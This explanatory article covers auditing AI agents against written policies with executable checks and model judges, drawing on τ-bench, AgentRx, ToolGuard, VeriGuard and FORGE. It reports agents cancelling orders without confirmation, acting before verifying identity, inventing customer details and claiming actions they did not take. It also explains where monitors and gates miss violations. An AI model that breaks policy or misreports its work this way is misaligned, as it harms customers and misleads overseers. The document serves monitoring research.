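# Executable checks for auditing AI agents against a written policy

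## Agents, written policies and recorded runs

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling software tools over several steps. Companies use these agents for jobs such as customer service, where an agent can look up an order, change a booking or issue a refund. They give the agent a written policy that sets out what it may do and under what conditions. The software around the agent keeps a record of the whole conversation, including every tool request and response. A person can check whether the agent obeyed its policy by reading the record, but this is slow. *AGENTRX* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 20 minutes per customer-service record for annotators who marked each failure by hand.

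An executable check is a short program that does a small part of that reading. It takes the record and returns pass or fail for a single requirement, such as that the agent never cancelled an order before the customer agreed. Running it on another thousand records takes almost no extra effort. The hard parts are writing the right checks and working out which of their results to trust.

### Tools and policies

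A language model on its own only produces text. To act, it writes a *tool call*, which consists of a tool's name and some arguments, such as an order number. A program outside the model executes the call and returns a *tool result*, which the model reads before choosing its next step. A *read call* only fetches data. A *write call* changes stored data, for example by cancelling an order, and someone may have to repair the damage if the call was a mistake. A *run* is the complete, ordered record of one task, including its messages, tool calls and tool results. Many papers call this a "trajectory" or "trace".

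The *domain policy* holds the rules for the job. Much of the research on agents that work under such a policy uses a test environment called τ-bench. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built it at Sierra, a company that makes customer-service agents. The agent in τ-bench serves customers of a fictional online shop or airline. A second language model plays the customer and follows instructions that the agent cannot see. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) lists 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders in the shop's database, and gives the agent six tools for reading it and seven for writing to it.

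Under the retail policy, the agent must first identify the customer by e-mail address or by name and postcode. It may cancel an order only while the order's status is "pending", and it must check the status first. The customer must also say either that she no longer needs the order or that she placed it by mistake. Before any write call to an order, the agent must list the details of the action and get an explicit yes.

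The airline policy has more conditions and exceptions. A customer can cancel within 24 hours of booking, while later cancellations depend on factors such as cabin class and travel insurance. A payment may combine at most one travel certificate, one credit card and three gift cards. If a flight is late, the agent may offer a certificate as compensation only when the customer also changes or cancels the reservation.

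### A short run with two faults

The following run is invented, with simplified tools. The idea for the miscount comes from an example in a paper by Barke and colleagues.

1. The customer asks how many T-shirt options are available, adds that she wants to cancel an order, and gives her e-mail address.
2. The agent calls the customer look-up tool with that address. The tool returns her user ID.
3. The agent calls the product tool for T-shirts. The result lists 12 variants, 10 of them available.
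4. The agent tells the customer that 11 options are available, and asks for the order number and her reason for cancelling.
5. The customer gives the number and writes that she no longer needs the order.
6. The agent calls the order tool. The result shows that the order is hers and that its status is "pending".
7. The agent calls the cancellation tool with the order number and the reason. The tool returns the order with the status "cancelled".
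8. The agent tells the customer that it has cancelled the order.

The agent followed most of the procedure correctly. It identified the customer in step 2, had an acceptable reason by step 5 and checked the order's status in step 6. But the number in step 4 is wrong, since the tool result in step 3 gives 10. The agent also didn't get confirmation before step 7, since it neither listed what it was about to do nor got a yes. The policy requires that confirmation even though the customer had asked for the cancellation herself, and it could let a customer catch a mistyped order number.

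### Grading by the final state

Final-state grading scores a run by comparing the database at the end with the expected one. Each τ-bench task has a hand-written list of the write calls that a correct agent would make, and those calls determine the expected database. For the invented run, the expected database is the original with one order cancelled. The run passes because its final database matches exactly.

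τ-bench adds a second test for tasks in which the customer needs a piece of information. The task's authors list strings that must appear in the agent's messages, and the reward is a product of two terms, each of them 0 or 1:

reward = (final database matches) × (required strings appear)

The invented run would score 0 because of step 4 if "10" were listed as a required string, and 1 otherwise. The string test is rather crude, since a "10" in a price would also satisfy it. Neither term of the reward checks for the missing confirmation in step 7. Yao and colleagues describe a reward of 1 as necessary but not sufficient for a good run, and give the example of an agent that acts without explicit confirmation.

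Grading by database comparison still has advantages. No two conversations take the same course, and this method leaves the agent free to phrase and order things as it likes. It needs no human reader and gives the same answer every time. It also catches any breach that changes the data. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (Mishra, Saeidi and colleagues, 2025) describes a GPT-4o agent that tried to exchange an office chair and a pet bed from an order whose status was no longer "delivered", which the retail policy forbids. If such an exchange goes through, the comparison shows the change to the database. The comparison also catches agents that report success when the data are wrong, a failure that *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examines at length.

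Breaches that leave no mark go undetected, and several groups that have tried to count them have found many. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on the retail and airline tasks of τ-bench, four times per task. They then used GPT-5 as a *model judge* (a language model that assesses a run) to look for six kinds of fault. Four concerned integrity: disallowed actions, misstated policy, claims about actions that the agent had not taken, and misreported data. The other two were ignored wishes and unanswered questions. About 27% of GPT-5's successes contained at least one fault, as did 78% of Mistral-Large-3's successes on the airline tasks. GPT-5's success rate in retail falls from 79% to 58% if only successes without faults count.

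*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) reports a higher figure still for an older model. Of 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs with a perfect reward on the successor test τ²-bench, 48 (83%) broke at least one procedural rule, again according to a model judge. Across all 140 Claude runs examined, passing and failing, 449 of the 723 recorded violations were cases where the agent wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same message. The policy forbids this, but it does no obvious harm. In one run described in detail, a customer had seven flight reservations, two of them unwanted duplicates. The agent cancelled the right two and earned full marks. The paper's checking tool flagged the messages that mixed text with tool calls, a remark that the new itinerary "makes more sense", and the agent's failure to fetch the reservations again afterwards. The last is a weaker sort of breach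 than breaking a sentence of the policy, because the agent departed from a plan that a language model had predicted for the task.

The same method also found seven serious cases, in which o4-mini changed accounts without verifying the customer's identity. A single percentage of "successes with violations" combines trivial and serious violations. The percentage also depends on which omissions are counted. *Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026), for example, covers only runs that reached the right outcome even though the agent had skipped a required look-up.

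Because the grade depends so heavily on the database, it also depends heavily on write calls. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that write calls make up only 14–18% of the steps in τ-bench runs. They compared the numbers of write and read calls in each run with those in a successful reference run, then used logistic regression to predict success from the differences. For Claude Sonnet 4 on the airline tasks, each surplus or missing write call was associated with 96% lower odds of success, compared with 19% lower odds for each surplus or missing read call. Write calls do deserve closer attention, but part of this gap results from how the test is graded, because only write calls can change the database.

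### Later versions and wrong answer keys

A person specifies the expected database, and in the original τ-bench it is often wrong. One retail answer key requires the agent to exchange an item for an identical one, although the policy calls for a different option. An airline key requires it to issue a $150 certificate to a customer who wanted neither to change nor to cancel the flight. An agent that obeys the policy fails these tasks. Cuadron and colleagues also found instructions too vague to have a single right answer in 31 of 50 airline tasks and 53 of 115 retail tasks. A typical vague instruction is for the customer to pay with "the credit card" when she has two on file. Princeton HAL's leaderboard page, *τ-bench (airline, original)*, reports known faults in 24 of the 50 airline tasks.

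Cuadron and colleagues checked every task by hand and published a corrected set. GPT-5, at medium reasoning effort, passed 45.3% of the original airline tasks and 78.9% of the corrected ones, with no change to the agent. Any study that uses the original grades to decide whether a check was right inherits the errors in those grades.

In τ²-bench, Barres and colleagues extended the benchmark with a telecom domain in which the simulated customer also has tools, 15 for reading and 15 for writing, and can switch a phone's airplane mode on or off when the agent asks. A telecom run therefore contains tool calls from both the agent and the customer. Grading can now combine the database check with conditions on the final state, required information, required tool calls, or plain-language statements about the conversation, though the telecom tasks use only the conditions on the final state. Barres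 and colleagues also found that the simulated customer made errors in 40% of the retail conversations they examined, and critical errors in 12%. In telecom, where the tools constrain what the customer can do, the figures were 16% and 6%.

τ²-bench reused the airline and retail tasks, including their faults. Later papers call the corrected edition τ²-verified. In March 2026 Sierra released a third version, *𝜏³-Bench*, which includes many of the corrections. It also adds spoken conversations and a banking domain whose policy an agent has to piece together from 698 documents. The banking tasks are still scored on the final state of the database.

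### Where checks come from

A check covers the steps of a run as well as its end. For the invented run, a *static rule* could find each cancellation call and test whether a confirmation came before it. Someone writes a static rule once, from the policy and the tool descriptions, before seeing any run. A *dynamic check*, written for this particular run, could count the available variants in the result of step 3 and compare the count with the number in step 4.

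Programmers have checked ordinary software in similar ways for decades. In the 1980s Bertrand Meyer built what he called design by contract into his programming language Eiffel. Each routine has a precondition, which the caller must satisfy, and a postcondition, which the routine must then satisfy. For a routine that cancels an order, the precondition might be that the order is pending, and the postcondition that it is cancelled. Eiffel can test both while the program runs. Runtime verification, a research field that took its name around 2000, extends this to whole sequences of events. A monitor follows one execution and tests it against a formal specification, such as "no payment before a login". This is much easier than proving that no possible execution breaks the rule, but it covers only the executions that happen. Daikon, which Michael Ernst and colleagues developed in the late 1990s,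 infers the properties from recorded executions instead. It reports those that held in every recorded execution as likely invariants, though some held only by chance in that sample.

Barke and colleagues explicitly draw the link to contracts and argue that agents need a similar notion of correctness for whole runs. The analogy is weaker in one respect, because Meyer's conditions refer to variables with definite values, whereas an agent's policy and much of its run are prose. A program can read the status "pending" from a field in a tool result, but it is harder to code a check for whether "sure, if you think that's best" counts as an explicit yes.

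### Flags, violations and error rates

So checks make mistakes, and counting them takes a few terms. A *flag* is a fail verdict from a check before anyone has confirmed it. A *violation* is a real breach of the policy or a real inconsistency, as settled by review. A flag with no violation behind it is a *false positive*, or false alarm, and a violation that no check flags is a *false negative*. Suppose a set of checks goes through 1,000 runs, 50 of which contain a violation (the numbers are made up):

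| | Violation | No violation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

*Precision* is the share of flagged runs that contain a violation, here 40 of 135, or 30%. *Recall* is the share of runs with a violation that the checks flagged, 40 of 50, or 80%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of clean runs that the checks flagged, 95 of 950, or 10%. Because clean runs far outnumber runs with a violation, about 70% of the flagged runs contain no violation, even with a false-positive rate of 10%. The table counts runs, and counting steps or flags instead would give different figures for the same checks.

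Papers do not always distinguish between these rates. Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline successes that their judge had flagged and upheld about 95% of the flags, which is the judge's precision. They call the remaining 4.8–6.2% "false positives", but this is a share of the flags, not the false-positive rate in the table. Measuring recall would also require reading the successes that the judge did not flag.

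## How a check written as code reaches a verdict

A check raises a flag only after several stages, and a mistake in any of them can make the flag wrong. AgentRx, which Barke and colleagues built at Microsoft Research, is a good example because its code keeps those stages separate. Its purpose is narrower than auditing, because it only looks in failed runs for the "critical failure", the first mistake from which the agent never recovered. But most of the system doesn't depend on the run having failed, so the same checks could also be used on successful runs.

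### From raw log to report

The code that Barke and colleagues released works in six stages:

1. A program converts the raw log to a common format, a numbered list of steps. Each step holds one or more events, with fields for who acted, which tool they used and what the text was.
2. A language model reads the tool descriptions and the policy, and writes the static rules.
3. A language model reads the task and the run, and writes the dynamic checks.
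4. A checking program evaluates the checks at each step and puts every fail in a log, together with the evidence for it.
5. A model judge reads the run and the log, then names the critical step and the kind of failure.
6. A last program plots how often each kind of failure occurred.

Conversion has to come first because log formats differ a lot between agents. The code can convert logs from τ-bench, Flash (a Microsoft system for troubleshooting cloud incidents) and Magentic-One (a team of agents that browse the web and handle files). For any other format, it falls back on a language model. If that model drops a tool result, every check that needs the result can go wrong, even a carefully written one.

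Each stage saves its output to files, and a user can run the stages one at a time. The user can therefore read the static rules and remove a bad one before it is applied to any run, or correct one check and repeat only the fourth stage.

The policy is optional. Flash and Magentic-One have none, so their static rules can rest only on the tool descriptions. Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* gives an example from each source: "The API must return a valid JSON response" (JSON is a standard text format for structured data) comes from a tool description, and "Do not delete data without user confirmation" comes from a policy. The first check tests the tool, not the agent, so a flag from it may explain why a run failed but isn't evidence that the agent broke a rule.

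### The formal definition

Barke and colleagues define all this with a small amount of notation, slightly simplified here. A run of n steps is T = ⟨s₁, …, sₙ⟩, where sₖ is step k. The part of the run up to and including step k is T≤k. S is the set of static rules, which depends only on the tools and the policy. Dₖ is the set of dynamic checks for step k, which a model writes from the tools, the task and T≤k. The model also sees S while it does this, which should help it avoid writing the same check twice. The checks available at step k are the union of the two sets:

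Cₖ = S ∪ Dₖ

Each check c has two parts. The guard condition g decides whether the check applies at this step, and returns 1 or 0. The assertion φ is the actual test, and returns "satisfied" or "violated". Both can look at the current step and everything before it. The result of check c at step k is a pair, a verdict and some evidence e:

- (skip, no evidence) if g(T≤k, sₖ) = 0
- (φ(T≤k, sₖ), e) if g(T≤k, sₖ) = 1

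The log V is the set of all triples (k, c, e) where check c in Cₖ came out as violated at step k with evidence e.

Because a check uses only T≤k, later events can't change its verdict on step k. If the agent makes a cancellation and the customer agrees to it only two messages later, the check still fails, as it should. The restriction also means the checks could in principle run while the agent is still working. This isn't possible in AgentRx's cheaper mode, where a model reads the complete run and writes all the dynamic checks at once.

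### The cancellation step, worked through

In step 7 of the invented retail run, the agent calls the cancellation tool with an order number and a reason. Suppose C₇ contains four static rules and one dynamic check.

| Check | Source | Guard | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The order was pending before the cancellation | static | 1 | satisfied | status "pending" in step 6 |
| The reason is one of the two in the policy | static | 1 | satisfied | the reason in the call |
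| The customer agreed before the write call | static | 1 | violated | no list of details and no yes in steps 1–6 |
| An exchange involves only a delivered order | static | 0 | skip | none |
| The order number is the one the customer gave | dynamic | 1 | satisfied | the numbers in steps 5 and 7 |

Step 7 adds one entry to the log, for the missing confirmation. The log already has an entry from step 4, where a dynamic check caught the miscounted T-shirts. That check belongs to D₄ and is not used at step 7. Static rules, by contrast, belong to Cₖ at every step of every run, and their guards prevent them from flagging anything when they are irrelevant.

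The difference between "skip" and "satisfied" is easy to overlook because neither produces a flag. Counting skips as passes would give an agent that never exchanges anything a perfect record on exchanges. A misspelt tool name in a guard has a similar effect, because the rule never applies and so never flags anything. From the log alone, every agent appears to obey it. Counting how often each guard returned 1 would expose the problem.

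### What a check contains

The model that writes the checks has to fill in a fixed form. For the rule about pending orders, a completed form might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name | order_pending_before_cancellation |
| Type | protocol |
| Trigger | any step in which the agent calls the cancellation tool |
| Hint | Take the order number from the call. Find the latest earlier result for that order. Pass if its status is "pending", otherwise fail. |
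| Pass scenario | The look-up shows "pending" and the agent cancels. |
| Fail scenario | The look-up shows "delivered" and the agent cancels anyway. |
| Kind of check | Python |
| Code | the function below |

The trigger acts as the guard condition. It can specify a step number, a speaker, a tool or a text pattern, and a star in any of these places matches anything. The form also lists the kinds of failure a violation could indicate, such as a malformed tool call or a misread tool result, for the judge to use later.

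The code is a function that receives the run and the number of the current step, and returns True if the requirement holds. With simplified field names, the function for this rule could be:

```python
def order_pending_before_cancellation(run, k):
    order_id = run[k].arguments["order_id"]
    for step in reversed(run[:k]):
        if step.tool == "get_order_details":
            if step.result["order_id"] == order_id:
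                return step.result["status"] == "pending"
    return False
```

The function takes the order number from the cancellation call and reads backwards through the earlier steps. When it finds a look-up of the same order, it returns True if the status was "pending" and False otherwise. If it reaches the start of the run without finding a look-up, it returns False, because the policy requires the agent to check the status first. If the function didn't compare order numbers, it could return True for cancelling one order based on the status of the customer's other order.

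The hint must describe the procedure in two to eight sentences, so that people who don't read Python can follow the check. A programmer can also compare the hint with the code, and if they differ, at least one is wrong. The form also requires at least one explicit "return True" in every function. A Python function that ends without returning anything returns None, which Python treats as false in a test, so a check with no "return True" might never pass. The requirement doesn't help if the function has several branches and only one of them lacks a return.

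The form offers six named types, plus "any" for whatever doesn't fit:

| Type | Example for the retail shop |
|---|---|
| Schema | A cancellation call contains both an order number and a reason. |
| Protocol | The agent cancels an order only if its status is "pending". |
| Relational | The number of options the agent states equals the number in the tool result. |
| Provenance | The order number in a call appeared earlier, in a message or a tool result. |
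| Temporal | The customer's yes comes before any write call. |
| Capability | The agent does not promise something that none of its tools can do. |

Barke and colleagues label the count check relational and the confirmation check temporal, while the other four examples only illustrate what the names suggest. The boundaries between labels are loose. One check for Flash is labelled "capability", but it tests whether the agent ran a database query already in its plan and ran it on the right group of servers. "Provenance" would have fitted at least as well. A wrong label doesn't change the verdict, since neither the guard nor the assertion uses it.

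### Requirements that need a model

Python suits requirements about structured fields, such as whether an argument is present, two values are equal or an item is on a list. For requirements that depend on prose, such as whether the customer explicitly said yes, a check can instead have a language model answer a question about the run. Barke and colleagues call the first kind of check programmatic and the second semantic.

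A semantic check has the same trigger as a programmatic one. The confirmation check, for example, applies only when the agent calls a tool that cancels, exchanges, returns or modifies something, and the program can find those calls without a model. The model gets the policy, the task, the current event and some surrounding events. It also gets a form that specifies which two to four events to examine and lists criteria to mark one by one.

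Each criterion can come out as a clear pass, a clear fail or unclear. The model is instructed to ignore unclear results and pass the step unless a criterion clearly fails, even if every result is unclear. So ambiguous or missing evidence counts in the agent's favour. This should reduce false alarms, but a vague "okay then" from a customer may pass as consent. A pass from such a check is therefore weaker evidence than a pass from the Python function above.

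### The same division in a test for coding agents

This split also appears outside customer service. *ANCHOR* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that repair software. The agent has to fix a bug or make some other change while following the developer's instructions about how to do so, such as to edit only one folder or to reproduce the bug before fixing it. The test has 358 tasks with 2,836 single requirements. Another 600 items cover relations between requirements: both must hold, one must come before the other, or one takes priority.

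Every item on an ANCHOR checklist has a question, a pass condition and a place to look for evidence, which can be the changed code, the run or the messages the agent attached to its changes. Items that code can decide use one or more of eight ready-made rules. These rules test which files the agent changed, how many files or lines it changed, whether it ran a certain command or used a certain option, whether actions came in the right order, whether the code imports a named module, and whether a text matches a pattern. AgentRx has a model write a new function for each Python check, whereas ANCHOR only fills in the parameters of an existing rule. That leaves less room for programming errors, but a requirement that fits none of the eight rules has to go to a model.

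Zhu and colleagues choose between code and model for each pass condition separately, and none of their ten categories of requirement belongs wholly to one side:

| Subject | What code can test | What needs judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Scope of changes | which files and how many lines changed | whether the change breaks compatibility |
| Dependencies | whether the code imports a named module | whether it respects a general policy on dependencies |
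| Testing | whether and when the agent ran a test command | whether the tests are adequate |
| Final report | whether certain words appear in it | whether it is complete and matches what the agent did |

They also measured how well their model judge agrees with people. Five senior engineers labelled 480 checklist items as pass or fail, and the judge agreed with the majority label on 89.4% of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.78. The engineers' agreement with one another was 0.83. The judge's kappa was 0.86 for requirements that a simple rule could have settled, 0.79 for straightforward questions of meaning, and 0.69 for relations of order and priority. Even where a simple rule would have been enough, the judge differed from the engineers on some items, which is a good reason to use code wherever it can do the check.

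In most of the disagreements, the judge was too lenient. 41% involved conditions the agent had only partly met, which the judge tended to pass. In another 27%, it accepted actions done in the wrong order because both had eventually happened. In 19%, it was lenient with agents that acknowledged a requirement in their final message but didn't act on it. These results and AgentRx's rule about unclear evidence suggest that model-judged checks of this design will miss violations more often than they flag violations that didn't happen, though the measurements come from a single judge on coding tasks.

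The best of the 19 combinations of model and surrounding software was Claude Opus 4.8 with the coding program Cline. It met 70.1% of the individual requirements and completed 43.6% of the tasks, but passed the entire checklist on only 19.0%. This last figure is a little unfair, because ANCHOR's verdicts are only pass or fail. If a developer writes that one requirement outranks another and the agent sacrifices the lesser one as instructed, the check on their relation passes, but the lesser requirement still fails, and so does the whole checklist. The formal definition in AgentRx could handle this case, since a guard could return 0 to skip a requirement that another has overridden. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their score would need extra labels to do this. The lack of a skip can also help the agent, because a requirement of the form "if X, do Y" can count as a pass when X never happened.

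### The log and its reader

An AgentRx log entry gives the step number, the check's name, type and hint, a severity, the event that triggered the check and the kinds of failure it might indicate. This is often enough for a person to see what went wrong without reading the run from the start. The entry is less helpful when the violation is an omission, because no single event shows it. To confirm that a customer never agreed to something, for example, the reader has to go through all the earlier messages.

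The model judge receives the log along with the task and the run. It is told that some violations may be false positives and others may be unrelated to the failure. It may overrule violations and doesn't have to give a verdict on each one. It looks for the first step whose violations are enough to explain the failure, so that correcting the step would plausibly have changed the outcome.

In the τ-bench run behind the T-shirt example, the human annotators marked two faults. The agent gave out product information before it had identified the customer, and it later miscounted the shirts. The annotators named only the miscount as the critical failure, because the agent did identify the customer before it revealed anything personal. An auditor checking whether the agent followed its policy needs to know about both faults, so the log is more useful to them than the judge's answer.

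### When the check itself crashes

The formal definition allows three verdicts, but real code can also stop with an error. The T-shirt check raises an error if it finds no number in the agent's message, if it finds no earlier result from the product tool, or if that result isn't valid JSON. In each case, it stops before comparing anything. However, its hint describes a missing product result as a fail, which doesn't match what the code does.

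The function for pending orders has a similar weakness. Suppose the agent looks up the right order, then mistypes the number in a second look-up and gets an error message. The function reads backwards, so it reaches the error message first. It crashes when it looks for an order number that the message doesn't contain, even though the agent had checked the status correctly.

A program that runs thousands of checks needs a rule for handling these errors, and counting them all as fails or all as passes gives misleading results. In a made-up example, a check correctly flags 12 runs and crashes on 28 others in which the agent did nothing wrong. If the program counts crashes as fails, it reports 40 flags, and the check's precision drops from 100% to 30%. If it counts them as passes, precision stays at 100%, but the results don't show that the check never examined those 28 runs, so any violation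 among them would have gone unnoticed.

It is safer to record "error" as a separate result and send those cases back to whoever maintains the checks. Some will be real violations. If an agent states how many shirts are available without an earlier product result, it may well have invented the number, and a better version of the check would return False. Invalid JSON from the tool is not evidence of a violation by the agent. If the agent's message contains no number, the guard should have returned 0. Within AgentRx, the same missing evidence can produce different results depending on the kind of check. A Python check may crash where a model-judged check marks the criterion as unclear and lets the step pass.

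## Static rules: turning a policy document into code

The airline policy in τ²-bench allows a customer to cancel a reservation within 24 hours of booking. Code can check that condition with a single subtraction, but it must also check the other grounds for cancelling: the airline has cancelled the flight, the booking is in business class, or the customer has travel insurance that covers her reason. Once she has flown any part of the trip, she can't cancel on any of these grounds, and the agent has to transfer her to a human.

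### The 24-hour rule as a function

With simplified field names, a function for the whole rule could be:

```python
def cancellation_allowed(booking, now, reason_is_covered):
    if booking.any_flight_flown:
        return False
    return (
        now - booking.created_at <= timedelta(hours=24)
        or booking.cancelled_by_airline
        or booking.cabin == "business"
        or (booking.has_insurance and reason_is_covered)
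    )
```

The guard condition returns 1 only when the agent calls the cancellation tool. The function then needs five pieces of information:

| Information | Where to find it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Current time | the time of the cancellation call | The check uses the clock of the computer it runs on. |
| Booking time | the reservation record | The agent never looked it up, or the record has no time zone. |
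| Flights flown or cancelled | the flight records | The run contains only the customer's account. |
| Cabin and insurance | the reservation record | The agent looked up a different reservation. |
| Reason for cancelling | the customer's messages | The reason is in prose, so a model has to classify it. |

τ-bench's airline policy fixes the current time at an afternoon in May 2024. A check that used the computer's own clock would find every booking years old, and would flag every cancellation that relied on the 24-hour ground. Outside a test environment, an auditor may go through the runs days after they happened, so the check has to use the time of the call. The code above also treats a booking made exactly 24 hours ago as recent enough. The policy leaves that open, and whoever writes the check has to choose.

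The check has to take the booking time from the airline's record. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer who insisted on having booked ten hours earlier, although the record showed that the 24 hours had long passed. The agent was about to issue a refund based on the customer's claim, but a verification step blocked it. In this step, the same model reviews each proposed action under a different prompt. A check that took the booking time from the conversation would have allowed the refund.

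If the agent never looked up the reservation, the run contains no booking time. A program that runs alongside the agent can fetch the record itself, but the record may have changed by the time of a later audit. The function also tests only the cancellations the agent attempted. If the agent wrongly turns away a customer who booked three hours ago, it makes no cancellation call, so the check doesn't flag the error.

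Most groups that have published such rules use them as a *gate*, which runs the function just before a call and blocks the call if the function returns False. An auditor can apply the same function to a stored run and flag the call instead. A wrong rule does more harm in a gate, where it blocks legitimate work, than in an audit, where it wastes a reader's time.

### Rules written by hand

The simplest way to get such functions is for a programmer to read the policy and write them. Sah and colleagues did this to audit 2,970 τ-bench runs by two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, in three agent designs. Their script looks for three classes of violation:

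- *Authentication*: the agent makes a consequential write call before it has verified the customer's identity.
- *Authorization*: the agent makes an irreversible change without summarising it and getting an explicit yes.
- *Data integrity*: the agent invents an argument, or uses an identifier with no basis in the data it has retrieved.

The share of runs with each class of violation varied enormously:

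| Class of violation | GPT-OSS-20B, airline | GLM-4-9B, airline | GPT-OSS-20B, retail | GLM-4-9B, retail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication | 1.3% | 42.4% | 0.0% | 1.3% |
| Authorization | 10.7% | 20.7% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Data integrity | 14.4% | 68.9% | 93.7% | 45.9% |

In one retail run included in these figures, the customer didn't want to share personal details. The agent searched for "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, the tool accepted the search, and the run received full marks.

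The 93.7% is ambiguous because Sah and colleagues present it as a share of all runs in their table but treat it as a share of the unsafe successes in their discussion. Their definition of the data-integrity class is also ambiguous about identifiers from the customer. If the script accepted only tool results as a source, it would flag an order number that the customer had typed correctly.

To validate the script, they had GPT-OSS-20B review its labels in the role of a "senior auditor". They don't report how often it agreed with the script, and GPT-OSS-20B was also one of the two models under audit, so the cross-check is rather weak evidence that the labels are right.

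The script also covers only a small part of the policy. Its three classes omit the 24-hour rule, the limits on payment methods and the conditions for compensation. Someone would have to write a function for each of these and revise it whenever the airline changed its policy or its tools.

### Rules written by a model and repaired with tests

*Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model for most of this work. The system, which was developed at IBM Research and which others call ToolGuard, has two stages. In the first, a model lists the policy passages that apply to each tool. It splits compound rules into smaller ones, particularly where the policy joins conditions with "or". It sets aside any rule that a program could not test before the tool call, and records the reason for a human reviewer.

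For each remaining rule, the model writes examples of compliance and violation. In one example for the cancellation rule, a customer cancels an economy booking after 18 hours, which the policy allows. In another, a customer without insurance tries to cancel after 36 hours, which is against the policy.

In the second stage, a model turns the examples into software tests and writes a function that should pass them. The function can read the call's arguments, the conversation so far and the results of read-only tools. The model makes up the tool results used in the tests, such as a flight with two seats left. If a test fails or a type checker finds an error, the model gets the error message and tries again, until everything passes or it runs out of attempts.

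Zwerdling and colleagues compared the output of both stages with work they had done by hand. GPT-4o did best at the first stage, finding the relevant passages, with a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.77. Recall matters more here, because a reviewer can easily delete a superfluous passage but may not notice a missing one. Longer documents made the task harder. When the researchers added unrelated retail policies to the airline's, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.80 to 0.65.

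For the second stage, they wrote 61 tests that the model never saw. GPT-4.1's functions passed 82% of these on average when it worked from the hand-made list of passages, and 75% when it worked from GPT-4o's list. Pass rates for individual tools ranged from 54% to 100%. Failures were more common on the compliant cases, often because faulty code stopped the function before it reached a verdict.

A function can pass the model's tests and fail independent ones because the model's tests don't cover every case. For example, a function with the limit wrongly set at 30 hours would pass both the 18-hour and 36-hour examples. If the model misinterprets a sentence when it writes the examples, code written to pass them will tend to repeat the error.

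The functions still helped as a gate. Zwerdling and colleagues tried them on 22 τ-bench airline tasks, running each ten times. The average success rate rose from 45.0% to 68.5%, and the share of tasks that succeeded all ten times rose from 22.7% to 50.0%. But they chose these tasks because the customer asks for something the policy forbids, so the results are weak evidence of how often the functions would block a permitted request.

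*ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) applies a similar method to coding agents. Many software projects contain a file of instructions for these agents, often called AGENTS.md. An instruction's meaning can depend on the headings above it. For example, "Use pytest" under "Backend" and "Testing" should apply only to backend tests. Sharma's program therefore adds the headings to each instruction before a model turns it into a check. The model tries the check on the project's code and revises it if the flags look wrong. The program then tests the check's syntax and does a trial run.

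Of the 781 resulting Python checks, 780 had valid syntax. Sharma then ran the checks on the existing code of 12 projects and had people label a random sample of 384 flags. They judged 82.8% correct, so about one in six was a false alarm.

Some false alarms occur because the program is designed to take the strictest reading of an ambiguous instruction. For example, "Use pnpm" (a tool for installing software packages) becomes a rule that blocks npm, yarn and bun everywhere in the project, even if the developer had only one folder in mind. Sharma argues that developers can correct an overly strict rule by making the instruction more precise, whereas a violation that no check flags can go unnoticed.

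In a test with GPT-5.2 on 300 repair tasks, 88.3% of the final code changes had no violations when the agent received feedback from the checks, compared with 67.0% without feedback. But the same checks were used for both feedback and scoring, so an agent that obeyed a wrong check would also have scored better. The share of bugs fixed, a more independent measure, rose from 53.0% to 57.3%, so the strict rules at least didn't make the agent worse at fixing bugs.

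### Proofs and formal languages

Tests cover selected cases, but a proof can cover every possible input. Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, a system from Google, have a model write both a policy function and a contract for it. The contract consists of preconditions and postconditions like those in Meyer's design by contract. A program called Nagini then tries to prove a statement of the form

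{precondition} function {postcondition}

This notation, known as a Hoare triple, means that if the precondition holds before the function runs, the postcondition will hold afterwards. For the 24-hour rule, the precondition could be that the booking's age is not negative, and the postcondition that the function allows a cancellation only if the age is at most 24 hours or another ground applies. If the function used a 30-hour limit instead, Nagini could not prove the postcondition, and the model would have to correct the code.

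The proof can't catch a mistake that appears in both the contract and the function. If the model misread the policy as allowing 48 hours and wrote that into both, the proof would still succeed. Miculicich and colleagues try to prevent such errors by having a model list the ambiguities in the request and ask the user about them. When no user is available, the system picks the most plausible reading itself. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on a person confirming that the contract matches what they meant.

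The proof also doesn't cover the function's inputs. While the agent works, another model reads its messages and data and fills in arguments such as the booking time. If that model copies the wrong date, the function will still apply the 24-hour limit correctly, but to the wrong booking time.

These gaps may explain why verified functions still made mistakes. In a test of rules that bar certain users from certain web actions, the policy allowed 5–9% of the actions that the functions blocked, depending on the model (a precision of 91–95%). A separate test of attacks on agents doesn't show what the proofs add to security, because the attack success rate had reached 0% before Miculicich and colleagues added the proof step.

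Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, instead write the policy in Datalog, a language for database queries. Their system is called FORGE, and an earlier version circulated as PCAS. Slightly simplified, one of its rules for cancellations is:

```
Deny(call) :-
    CancelsReservation(call, booking),
    UserErrorReason(),
    ReservationRetrieved(booking),
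    not CancellationAllowedFor(booking).
```

The rule denies the call if all four conditions hold: the call cancels a booking, the customer gave her own error as the reason, the agent has retrieved the reservation, and no ground for cancelling applies. Further rules define each condition. If the agent never retrieved the reservation, this rule doesn't deny the call, so another rule has to check for the missing look-up.

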